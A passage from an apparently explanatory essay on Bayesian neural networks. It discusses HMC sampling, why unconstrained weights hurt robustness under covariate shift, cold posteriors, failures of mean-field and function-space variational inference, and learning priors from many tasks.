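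Bushnaq argues that chains can mix well in their predictions and still sample the posterior inaccurately, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. A simple function that generalises well typically occupies a much larger region of weight space than a complicated one. If the chains spend too much time in the small regions, the average will give the complicated functions too much influence, even when the chains' predictions agree.

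Poor mixing of weights can be harmless, though. Swapping two hidden units, with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a chain that visits only one of the two arrangements misses no functions as a result. Bushnaq's guess that the chains jump between regions too readily is also doubtful. An accurate sampler that moves freely visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the greater danger is a chain that hardly ever crosses between regions. Bushnaq is right that chains can agree even when they have all missed a region, and Izmailov and colleagues concede this.

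Later work suggests that adequate sampling is feasible, at least for smaller problems. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) tested a fully connected network on a small regression dataset and a convolutional network on pictures of clothing, and found that the quality of the averaged predictions levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. The 2021 comparisons of priors used one chain each, so they may have missed some of the posterior's variety.

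Bushnaq also relies on the claim that HMC generalised worse than ordinary training, which would be surprising if nothing can beat Bayesian updating. But HMC did better on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, with about 90% accuracy compared with 83% for ordinary training. It lost this advantage only when the test images were corrupted, for example by blur or noise. Both methods then averaged about 71%, compared with 77% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, and when the corruption was severe, even a single ordinary network did better than HMC. HMC could do this badly on corrupted images even if it sampled the posterior well.

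### Weights that never affect the training predictions

The explanation comes from Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Let w be one weight in a network and v all the others. Suppose that w is independent of v under the prior, and that changing w has no effect on the network's output at any training input. Then

p(w, v) = p(w) p(v) and p(D | w, v) = p(D | v).

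Bayes' rule gives

p(w, v | D) = p(D | v) p(v) p(w) / p(D) = p(v | D) p(w).

The posterior of w is therefore exactly its prior, and w is still independent of the other weights. More data of the same kind would not change this. The derivation uses the exact posterior, so a better sampler would give the same result.

The lemma applies to real data such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Many pixels near the edges are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. In a fully connected network, the weight from such a pixel to a hidden unit only multiplies zero, so each posterior draw gives it a new random value from the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead searches for the single most probable setting, so it sets the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest.

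The difference appears when a test image has noise at its edges. Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, and use the standard deviations from the experiments, 0.1 for the prior on each weight and 3 for the noise. The dead pixels then add a random amount to each hidden unit's input, with a standard deviation of about √(100 × 0.1² × 3²) = 3. A ReLU unit that receives −1 from the rest of the image should be off, but is now on in about 37% of posterior draws. Averaging over the draws does not cancel the disturbance, because a ReLU passes on only positive values. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random contributions do cancel in the mean, so the noise only widens the error bar.

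The researchers measured the effect on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

| MNIST test images | Single most probable weights | Average over HMC draws |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that the treatment of the unused weights made no difference.

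The same thing happens when inputs vary but always satisfy a linear equation. Suppose two pixels have equal values in every training image, and their weights w₁ and w₂ have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance. The contribution of the two pixels x₁ and x₂ is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2.

In training, the last term is always zero, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, and their difference keeps its prior. That random difference affects the prediction on a test image where the two pixels differ. For convolutional networks, the relevant equations are those that hold within every small patch of the image. This fits the results, since shifting a digit sideways barely changes the patches, while noise breaks the equations. A 20-layer residual network classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when its predictions were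 averaged over weights sampled by HMC, and 69% with a single setting of the weights, although HMC was more than 5 points better on clean photographs.

A very small training set also leaves many directions undetermined. With 50 MNIST images, the HMC average classified 53.4% of test digits correctly, and the single setting classified 66.4% correctly. With 1,000 images, both scored about 90%.

The working prior in these experiments is wrong because it leaves out people's knowledge that specks in a corner do not turn a 3 into an 8. It puts an independent Gaussian on every weight, which treats a corner pixel as no less likely to matter than a central one. If tasks came from this prior, a learner would be right to become unsure when corner pixels are lit. Bayesian updating is optimal only on average over tasks drawn from the prior, and reading handwritten digits is not a typical task under this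 one.

### Changing the prior to follow the inputs

The proposed repair gives the weights of the first layer the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction in which the inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing, and the weights have a variance of only ε. The random contribution of a dead pixel almost disappears. This prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, so it does not count the labels twice.

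It made the fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 more robust, especially to noise, and brought both close to ensembles of separately trained networks. Changing only the shape of the independent priors did not work. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried Laplace, Student-t and other distributions, and all did badly on noise, brightness and fog.

The new prior solved only part of the problem. It gave little improvement for a convolutional network on MNIST, where the researchers needed a second prior that limits the sum of the weights in each filter. In another test, ten extra pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards, and the fully connected network's accuracy was 87.0% with the new prior, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian. Those pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the new prior allows them large weights.

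The prior assumes that whatever did not vary in training will not matter later. This is sensible for specks at the edge of a digit, but it would be dangerous for a warning light that stayed off throughout training.

### Large networks whose weights resemble the prior

The lemma requires a weight that has no effect on the training predictions. Kobialka and colleagues studied a looser version of this in networks with more units than they need. As such a network grows, the posterior distribution of a typical single weight comes to resemble its prior, which they called prior conformity.

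A linear network with M hidden units shows why:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M) x.

Suppose the data fix the slope at exactly 1. By symmetry, each product aₘbₘ then averages 1/M. With 100 units, the covariance between aₘ and bₘ is only 0.01, and each weight has nearly the same mean and variance as under a standard Gaussian prior. Every posterior draw computes the same line, but the weights viewed one at a time show little of what the network has learned, because the information is in the weak dependence among all 200 of them.

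Kobialka and colleagues checked this on small regression and classification tasks with up to 10 million draws from 10,000 chains. Weights in the middle layers closely followed their Gaussian priors, while many in the first and last layers did not. Substantial correlations between weights remained, and the data still appeared to influence the networks. This agrees with what Hron and colleagues proved for infinitely wide networks.

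So prior-like weights don't show that a posterior is useless, but they can be harmful. Some changes to the weights leave the function the same at every input, such as splitting one hidden unit into two that each contribute half its output. It doesn't matter that the data can't constrain these changes. Other changes leave the outputs the same only at the training inputs, as with dead pixels, and then the prior determines the outputs elsewhere. Kobialka and colleagues looked for redundancy in the units' responses to the training data, so they could not distinguish the two cases.

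### Unfamiliar inputs need not look uncertain

When images have dead pixels, a Bayesian network's predictions become too uncertain for digits that people can still read. Its predictions can also be too confident for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to help identify such inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use a two-function example to show that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee higher uncertainty at unseen inputs. In the four-input setting, such a prior could give probability 1/2 each to 0000 and 1111. One error-free label at a then rules out one of the functions, and the learner becomes certain about b, c and d, though it has seen none of them. That certainty may be entirely correct, but it means the learner's uncertainty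 can't be used to detect which inputs are new.

The variance of a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel starts at the same value everywhere and falls only near observed inputs, so the remaining uncertainty roughly shows where data are missing, as people hope. The kernels of wide ReLU networks lack this property because their prior variance changes with the input and their covariances do not simply fade with distance. D'Angelo and Henning computed exact posteriors for an infinitely wide ReLU network trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits. The inputs with the lowest uncertainty were not always digits, and one picture of clothing had much lower uncertainty than one test digit. Networks with cosine activations gave uncertainty much more like that of the squared exponential kernel, so this behavior also depends on the architecture.

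The weight prior can also change the error bars when it hardly affects the fit. In a one-dimensional regression with HMC, D'Angelo and Henning compared weight variances divided by the width of the network with variances that did not depend on the width. Both priors fitted the data well, but their error bars away from the data were very different. A test set drawn from the same input region as the training set would not show this difference.

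The HMC study found moderate results on photographs. One can score detection by the probability that a network is more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one. A network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.86 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, and 0.88 when they were photographs of house numbers. A specialised detection method scored 0.88 and 0.99. The network's confidence was therefore a useful signal, but worse than the specialised method, especially on the house numbers, which should have been easier to detect.

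A better prior can make a learner's uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function with two Gaussian processes, one of which had a periodic prior. On held-out data, the periodic prior roughly halved the mean squared error, from 0.029 to 0.014. It also made the model confident far outside the observed range, because it implies that the pattern continues there. That confidence is correct if the function is periodic. A prior close to Pr(f) should make a learner uncertain where the answer is uncertain, and the answer can be predictable even when the input is unfamiliar.

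### Cold posteriors

A separate line of evidence comes from networks that predict better when their users deliberately break Bayes' rule. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) described the effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They raised the posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

T is called the temperature, and T = 1 is ordinary Bayes. With T = 1/2, the learner counts every observation twice and squares the prior density. Squaring a Gaussian prior halves its variance.

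For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss improved greatly when the temperature T was below 1/10. Even at T = 1/10,000, the averaged predictions beat both the Bayes posterior (T = 1) and ordinary training. Lowering the temperature also improved calibration. On IMDB reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The researchers knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

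Cooling should not improve predictions if the prior and likelihood are right. After three zeros, the second learner in the four-input example favours 0000 over 0001 by 7 to 1. Cooling to T = 1/2 makes this 49 to 1 and raises the learner's confidence from 87.5% to 98%. If tasks come from that learner's prior, it is still right only 87.5% of the time, so cooling makes it overconfident. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data generated from a network's own prior, for which T = 1 was best. Because cooling did help on real data, something in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling had to be wrong there.

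Data augmentation explains much of the effect on CIFAR-10. This common practice trains the network on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. The copies are not independent observations, and there is no simple way to count them in a likelihood. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with augmentation turned off, and the effect disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the usual implementation of augmentation gives the training data too little weight, and that cooling restores it.

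The IMDB results are harder to interpret. Wenzel and colleagues found the effect there without data augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC on the same type of network, got the best accuracy and log-likelihood at T = 1. The two studies used different samplers. But inaccurate sampling can't be the only cause of the effect, because others found it in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior is exact, when the model assumes too much noise.

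A learner that assumes too much label noise has the wrong likelihood. If it assumes that the clerk gets one label in ten wrong, it treats each label as nine times as likely under a function that matches it as under one that doesn't. Cooling to T = 1/2 squares this ratio to 81, which is the ratio for a clerk who gets one label in 82 wrong. If the labels are in fact nearly perfect, cooling brings the learner closer to the truth. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that this is true of benchmark datasets, because their makers keep only images on which several people agree.

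Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tried to separate these explanations from a bad prior. A prior has more influence on a small dataset, because the log-likelihood grows with the number of observations and the log prior does not. If a bad prior causes the effect, cooling should therefore help more when there are fewer data. If Aitchison is right, the best temperature should stay the same in random subsets of a dataset. The effect grew stronger as the datasets shrank, as a bad prior would predict. Noci and colleagues also produced the effect with augmentation alone and with artificial curation alone, and concluded that a single fix was unlikely.

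A more direct test is to replace the prior. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for better priors by examining the weights of normally trained networks. Fully connected networks had more very large and very small weights than a Gaussian would produce, and neighbouring weights in convolutional filters were correlated. They built each pattern into a prior and obtained mixed results:

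- In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors lowered the error and log loss and removed the benefit of cooling. They made calibration worse on MNIST but better on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where they made the detection of unfamiliar images worse.
- In residual networks on CIFAR-10, correlated Gaussian priors improved accuracy, but more so at low temperatures, so the benefit of cooling grew.

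For fully connected networks, this is good evidence that the standard Gaussian was a poor choice. It also shows that a prior can improve accuracy without improving calibration or detection. For residual networks, turning off augmentation almost eliminated the effect, which again suggests that the effect comes from the likelihood.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that whenever cooling helps, the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data less closely than it should. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) asked whether a suitable prior could correct this underfitting without cooling, at T = 1.

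Widening the Gaussian prior did not work. Networks drawn from a wide prior were very confident, but networks drawn from the resulting posterior were not, whatever the width. This conflicts with the explanation Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues gave for the stability of their results, that confidence carries over from prior to posterior. Data augmentation may explain the difference, since the main experiments of the 2024 paper used it and the 2021 study did not.

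Marek and colleagues therefore put a prior on the network's predictions at the training images, without using the labels. With ŷₖ for the probability of class k, the log prior for each image is, up to a constant,

(α − 1) Σ max(log ŷₖ, v), summed over the classes.

When α is below 1, the prior gives more density to predictions that assign some classes a tiny probability. The limit v, for example −10, keeps the density bounded, because otherwise it would be impossible to normalise over the weights. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, strengthening this prior raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly the same as with a cold posterior. With α below 0.8, the sampler had to start from a network that already fitted the training data, because from a random start it got stuck at 10% accuracy.

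This prior's success does not mean that it describes what anyone believes. With three classes and one setting of α, it gives the prediction (49.99999%, 49.99999%, 0.00002%) about 300 times the density of (99%, 0.5%, 0.5%), because it favours tiny probabilities rather than confidence itself. A second prior favours confidence directly, with a density proportional to the largest predicted probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. When the label with the largest predicted probability is correct, multiplying this density by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cooled likelihood. Marek and colleagues could not sample from the resulting posterior, but the identity shows that the belief that the labels are clean can be expressed by changing either the prior or the likelihood. A benefit from cooling therefore doesn't by itself show which of the two was wrong.

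*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) uses Bayesian neural networks to infer the settings of a scientific simulator from its output, with a prior over functions designed for that purpose. The networks gave more cautious answers than the usual method but needed much more data to predict equally well. Adjusting the temperature of the prior reduced this disadvantage. The study used a simple variational approximation to the posterior, which may account for part of the disadvantage.

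## Approximate inference as a second substitution

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs needed 512 specialised chips to get close to q(f | D), the posterior of the working prior. Most people who use Bayesian neural networks choose methods that need much less compute, and so report a third distribution, r. Two gaps separate r from Pr(f | D), the posterior they would like to have. The first is between Pr(f | D) and q(f | D), and comes from replacing Pr(f) with q(f). The second is between q(f | D) and r, and comes from approximate inference. A test score depends only on r, so it isn't enough to determine the size of either gap.

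### What variational inference optimises

Variational inference takes a family of convenient distributions and looks for the member r that maximises

L(r) = E_r[log p(D | f)] − KL(r, q).

The first term is the average log-likelihood of functions drawn from r, which measures how well they fit the data. The second is the divergence of r from the prior, so r pays a price for moving away from q. The prior enters the objective only through this price. An identity connects the objective to Bayes' rule:

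log q(D) = L(r) + KL(r, q(f | D)).

The left side does not depend on r, so raising L(r) brings r closer to the exact posterior by the same amount. If the family contains every distribution, the best r is the exact posterior. *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (Wild, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes variational inference as a constrained version of the optimisation problem that Bayes' rule solves.

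For neural networks, the usual family gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. This mean-field approximation needs only two numbers per weight, but it cannot represent any dependence that the data create between weights. Suppose that f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels that both equal 1 in all 100 training images. Each weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and the noise has variance 1. Under the exact posterior, w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior variance of 2, as in the earlier case of two equal pixels. The best mean-field approximation gives this difference a variance of only 0.02, because the sum of two independent weights can be well determined only if each weight is well determined.

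### Whether approximation can rescue a bad prior

Gelada and Buckman suspected that the usual priors are useless and that Bayesian neural networks predict well because approximate inference misses the true posterior. This could happen, for example, with a uniform prior over the 16 functions on four inputs, under which zeros at a, b and c tell us nothing about d. If we restrict r to the two constant functions, only 0000 fits the data, so r predicts a 0 at d with certainty. It will do well if most tasks are constant functions, but that success comes from the family we chose for r, not from the prior. We also can't use its certainty to judge how likely an error is, since r would be just as certain if one in eight tasks with zeros at a, b and c turned out to be 0001.

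However, the suggestion is hard to reconcile with the HMC results as an explanation of why Bayesian neural networks generalise. In those results, careful sampling from the posterior of a Gaussian weight prior beat ordinary training on clean test images, so the networks did not need a crude approximation to predict well.

A milder version of the suggestion is more plausible. In the two-pixel example, the mean-field approximation nearly removes the random contribution that the exact posterior adds when the pixels differ in a new image. If neighbouring pixels matter about equally, r is then closer to the truth than q's own posterior is. But the weight from a dead pixel keeps its independent prior, which the approximation can copy exactly, so the harm that such weights do on noisy images remains.

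### Wide networks that ignore the data

The mean-field approximation can also throw away everything the data taught. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove this under the following conditions:

- The network is fully connected, with any fixed number of hidden layers and M units in each. Every weight and bias has a standard Gaussian prior, and the network divides each sum over hidden units by √M.
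- The activation function φ is odd, meaning that φ(−a) = −φ(a), and its slope is bounded. The tanh function qualifies.
- The likelihood is Gaussian with constant noise variance.
- r is the best mean-field Gaussian approximation, the one that maximises L(r).
- The dataset stays the same as M grows.

The predictions of r at any finite set of inputs then converge to those of the prior. The simple form of the theorem leaves out the output bias, which could shift all predictions by a constant. Hron and colleagues showed that the exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process, which reflects the data.

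A linear network with one hidden layer and no biases shows what goes wrong:

f(x) = (1/√M)(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M) x.

Suppose 100 readings at x = 1, with noise variance 1, average 1. If the network is very wide, the exact posterior has a mean slope of about 0.99. Under the mean-field approximation, the mean of each product aₘbₘ is the product of the two means, so r can raise the mean slope only by moving the means of individual weights away from zero. Moving one mean by μ adds μ²/2 to the divergence. Reaching a mean slope of s therefore adds at least s√M to the divergence, while the fit improves by at most 100s. With more than 10,000 hidden units, the added divergence always exceeds the improvement in fit, so the best r has a mean slope of exactly zero. If r allowed a slight correlation between aₘ and bₘ, it could reach a mean slope of 1 at any large width while adding only about 1/2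 to the divergence in total.

The general proof has the same structure. With one hidden layer, the mean prediction of r differs from the prior's by at most a constant times KL(r, q)/√M. For the best r, the divergence has a bound that doesn't depend on the width, because the family includes the prior and no r can improve on the prior's fit by more than a fixed amount.

The bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size. If the dataset grows along with the network, the proof requires the network's width, M, to grow faster than n^(L+1), where n is the number of observations and L the number of hidden layers. With 1,000 observations and one hidden layer, n^(L+1) is a million. The effect appears in much narrower networks. With two observations, at −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that networks with more than 1,000 units had mean predictions within about 0.01 of the prior's.

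The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks. The average output of a ReLU unit is not zero, so r can change the prediction by moving only the output weights, each by a tiny amount. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which the best approximation learns something however wide the network is. But in their experiments on other datasets, wider ReLU networks tended to fit the data worse, and it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior.

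*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Majewski and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar collapse that does cover ReLU networks and classification. Its networks have one hidden layer and divide the sum over the hidden units by the number of units instead of its square root. With that scaling and a fixed prior centred at zero, the variance of the network's output under the prior shrinks towards zero as the width grows, so even the exact posterior would eventually stop reflecting a fixed dataset. This makes the result weaker evidence against the approximation, because the problem already lies in the prior.

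Practitioners often multiply the divergence term by a factor below 1, which weakens the prior's influence. Huix and colleagues show that in their setting the factor must be proportional to the ratio of observations to units, or one of the two terms in the objective dominates the other. They add that the resulting distribution does not concentrate as observations accumulate and is unrelated to the usual Bayesian posterior. Coker and colleagues suggest that such reweighting may counteract the divergence term's excessive influence. If so, an improvement from cooling a variational posterior may be a sign of poor inference, even when the prior and the likelihood are fine.

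### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues found another failure of the mean-field approximation, which affects networks of any width. They found the same failure in Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off hidden units at random for each prediction and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty. If a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has learned from two clusters of inputs, we would expect it to be less certain between the clusters than at either of them, but neither approximation can represent this.

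The proof is simplest for dropout when the weights into the hidden layer are fixed. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a bias c, and the output weights vᵢ vary independently, so their variances add:

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[vᵢ] · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var[c].

Here aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i, which changes linearly with x. Each squared term is zero on one side of some boundary and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, and between two points a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would also contain covariances, which can be negative, and the variance could rise between the clusters.

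With mean-field Gaussians, the weights into the hidden layer also vary, and the bound is slightly looser. On a line segment through the origin, the variance at any point closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. The same holds for a segment that crosses a coordinate plane at a right angle. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at inputs −1 and 1, it can be at most 0.14 at 0, or 0.1 with dropout. These limits follow from the approximating family alone, so changing the prior, the objective or the optimiser will not remove them.

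Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with HMC and with the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width, to find out whether q's own posterior has the missing uncertainty. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed almost exactly, and both gave much higher uncertainty between two clusters of data than at them. Under the approximations, uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than at them. Here the working prior led to sensible uncertainty and the approximation lost it, which is the reverse of what Gelada and Buckman suspected.

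The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers and enough units, both families can match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as one likes. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues that the mean-field assumption is not severely restrictive in deep networks, because depth can substitute for correlations between weights. But optimising the objective may not lead to a good approximation even when the family contains one. In Foong and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks, both methods were often about ten times too confident between clusters. When the mean-field optimisation started from a setting with the right uncertainty, further optimisation removed that uncertainty.

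They also measured the practical harm to active learning, where a learner asks for the label it is least certain about. The dataset describes ship engines with 14 measurements each. Each method started with 5 labels and obtained 50 more, chosen either by this rule or at random. The table gives the typical test error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

| Hidden layers and choice of labels | Gaussian process | Mean-field | Dropout |
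|---|---|---|---|
| One, by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| One, at random | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Four, by uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Four, at random | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network was nearly as accurate as the Gaussian process when the points to label were chosen at random. Choosing points by the network's own uncertainty was far worse than choosing at random, because it left whole clusters near the centre of the data unlabelled. The first comparison alone would not have revealed how poor that uncertainty was.

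### Moving the objective from weights to functions

Since only the predictions matter, the objective could leave out the weights and compare r with q as distributions over functions. One could then use a Gaussian process as the prior and a neural network as the approximation. But KL(r, q) is infinite whenever r gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under q.

For example, if f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, the values at 0, 1 and 2 always satisfy f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = 0. Under a Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−(t − t′)²), that equation holds with probability zero, but r gives it probability one. A network with a million weights is far more flexible, yet its values at more than a million inputs still can't vary freely. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, prove that the divergence is infinite for practically every network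 in use and every non-degenerate Gaussian process, meaning one whose values can vary freely at arbitrarily many inputs. It is also infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer if their widths differ. The objective is then minus infinity for every r, so it cannot rank the candidates, even though some of them may predict almost exactly as the Gaussian process does.

If the prior and the approximation use the same architecture, the divergence between their distributions over functions is at most the divergence between their distributions over weights, so it is finite. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relies on this bound, which requires q to come from a prior on weights again.

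An earlier method by Sun and colleagues compares r and q only at finite sets of inputs and averages the results over many of them. Burt and colleagues tested this approach on Bayesian linear regression, where they could compute the exact posterior. All the versions they tried overfitted to some extent. The full divergence is the largest divergence over all finite sets of inputs, so an average over some of them understates the penalty for moving away from the prior.

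*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) makes the divergence finite by adding a small constant γ to the variances of both distributions in every direction. It also replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in its weights, so that r becomes a Gaussian process. Suppose the prior has variance 1 in a direction in which the network cannot vary. With γ = 10⁻¹⁰, that direction adds about 11 to the divergence. This amount grows without limit as γ approaches zero, but a larger γ weakens the prior's influence.

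One test of the method modeled ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements by drifting buoys, using a Gaussian process prior that reflects the physics of fluids. The test log-likelihood was −6.6, compared with −22.7 for a function-space method whose prior came from the weights. Exact inference in a Gaussian process with a physical kernel reached −0.5. The better prior helped a great deal, but approximating the posterior still lost much.

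The result also depends on the inputs at which the method compares r with q. Cinquin and Bamler trained networks on pictures of clothing and used the networks' uncertainty to separate clothing from handwritten digits. Accuracy was 85% when half the comparison inputs were random noise and the rest training images, and 99.7% when they were Japanese characters. The comparison pulls r towards the prior at these inputs, so choosing them means choosing where the network should stay uncertain. Part of the 99.7% therefore comes from knowing that unfamiliar images would look like handwriting.

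Other methods avoid the infinite divergence. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps the ordinary divergence between weight distributions and adds a penalty for functions that are improbable under a Gaussian process at a finite set of points. Adding this penalty is the same as changing the weight prior. Wild and colleagues represent a random function by its M most important components instead of a network, and sample these components directly without assuming a Gaussian posterior. They prove that, for suitable likelihoods, the result is close to the best approximation possible with M components.

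Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, start from any prior that one can draw functions from, including a Bayesian neural network. Their method draws a function g from the prior, replaces its values at M chosen inputs, and spreads the correction to other inputs according to the prior's covariances:

f(x) = g(x) + Ψ(x)[u − g(Z)].

Z is the list of chosen inputs, u is the list of new values, and Ψ(x) is the set of weights that spreads the correction. The prior and the approximation both use this formula and differ only in the distribution of u, so the divergence reduces to one between two distributions over M numbers. If q is a Gaussian process and the method uses its exact covariances, the prior in this objective is still q. Otherwise, the prior is a replacement that has the same mean and covariances as q, given enough draws to estimate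 them, but may differ in other ways. Ortega and colleagues thus make the inference tractable partly by replacing q with another prior.

### Whether a posterior's spread measures uncertainty

In *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) use the optimisation form of Bayes' rule to challenge how even the exact posterior is interpreted. The posterior maximises L(r), which has no term for how often an interval will contain the right answer. They conclude that the posterior is just the best weighted collection of models relative to a given prior. If 90% of the collection predicts a value between 2 and 3, it does not follow that the true value lies there 90% of the time.

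This conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. The distribution that maximises L(r) is still a conditional distribution, just as the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to a set of numbers is still their average. If tasks come from q and the likelihood is right, 90% posterior intervals contain the answer 90% of the time, however one computes them. Melev and Kauermann's argument does show that the formula works equally well for any q, so the spread of the posterior is only as trustworthy as the prior, which is close to Gelada and Buckman's complaint. Melev and Kauermann's argument is stronger against r. Once someone has restricted the family, or reweighted or replaced the divergence, r is generally not the result of conditioning on the data, and its spread needs some other justification.

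Melev and Kauermann propose judging a prior by the coverage of its predictive intervals, averaged over datasets and new observations. They simulated a linear regression with 20 coefficients and 30 observations, and drew the true coefficients from a standard Gaussian. The priors they used for inference had variance 2 and were centred at whole numbers from −10 to 10. Intervals meant to cover 90% of new observations covered only about half when the centre was far from zero. The intervals had the same width for every centre, so the problem could not be detected from their width. The likelihood was correct and the model was simple enough to need no variational approximation, so the failure came from the prior.

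Melev and Kauermann also report slightly low coverage for the prior centred at zero, although this prior is wider than the distribution of the true coefficients and should produce intervals that are slightly too wide. With only ten repetitions, the shortfall may be due to chance.

Their remedy is to widen the intervals until they contain 90% of a separate set of 30 observations. This restored coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. It failed for more extreme priors because the observations lay so far out in the tails of the predictions that no sampled values reached them.

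### When two errors cancel

An approximation can make a bad prior look good. In the earlier example, two pixels are always equal in training. If the difference between their weights has a variance of 0.02 in real tasks, the exact posterior under q, which gives it a variance of 2, makes its standard deviation ten times too large. After 100 images, the mean-field approximation gives the correct variance of 0.02. A test on new images in which the pixels differ would therefore show that the model's uncertainty about the difference between the weights is correct.

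The agreement is a coincidence of the sample size. The mean-field variance is 2/(1 + n) after n images, although the images carry no information about the difference. The standard deviation is three times too large after 10 images and ten times too small after 10,000. The method would therefore pass a validation test on 100 images but give overconfident predictions when trained on 10,000.

Improving the inference while leaving the prior alone can reveal such a cancellation. In this example, a Gaussian r with correlated weights matches the exact posterior, and the uncertainty about the difference becomes far too large. When better inference makes predictions worse, the prior or the likelihood is wrong and the cruder approximation was compensating for the error. Swaroop and Foong's "purist" would take this as a reason to change the model, while their "pragmatist" would go back to the cruder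 method.

The opposite check removes the error from the prior and keeps the error from the approximation. It consists of drawing functions from q, generating artificial data from them, and running the same approximate inference on that data. Exact inference would be calibrated on average over these tasks, so any miscalibration beyond chance must come from r. In the two-pixel example with 100 images, the check would show that the standard deviations for the difference are ten times too small. This takes much less computation than running HMC on a large network, but the approximation may be better or worse on artificial data than on the real dataset.

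## Learning the prior from many tasks

Gelada and Buckman asked who could claim to know the real distribution of functions that solve classification tasks. Someone who has seen many tasks of one kind could at least estimate the distribution for that kind. Data can then correct the prior, which would otherwise be an assumption, although estimating it also requires assumptions.

### Estimating how often targets are constant

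The usual model has two levels. First, each task's target function f_j comes from Pr(f | C), where C is the population of tasks. Then the dataset D_j comes from f_j. The learner doesn't know Pr(f | C), so it picks a family of candidate priors q_ψ(f) with an adjustable parameter ψ. For J independent tasks, the evidence about ψ is the product of the marginal likelihoods:

q_ψ(D₁) · q_ψ(D₂) · … · q_ψ(D_J), where q_ψ(D_j) = Σ p(D_j | f) q_ψ(f), over all candidates f.

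Empirical Bayes sets ψ to the value that maximizes this product and uses q_ψ as the prior for the next task. Hierarchical Bayes also puts a prior on ψ, updates it by Bayes' rule, and averages over the remaining uncertainty about ψ. De Finetti's theorem leads to the same two-level model for anyone who thinks the order of the tasks doesn't matter.

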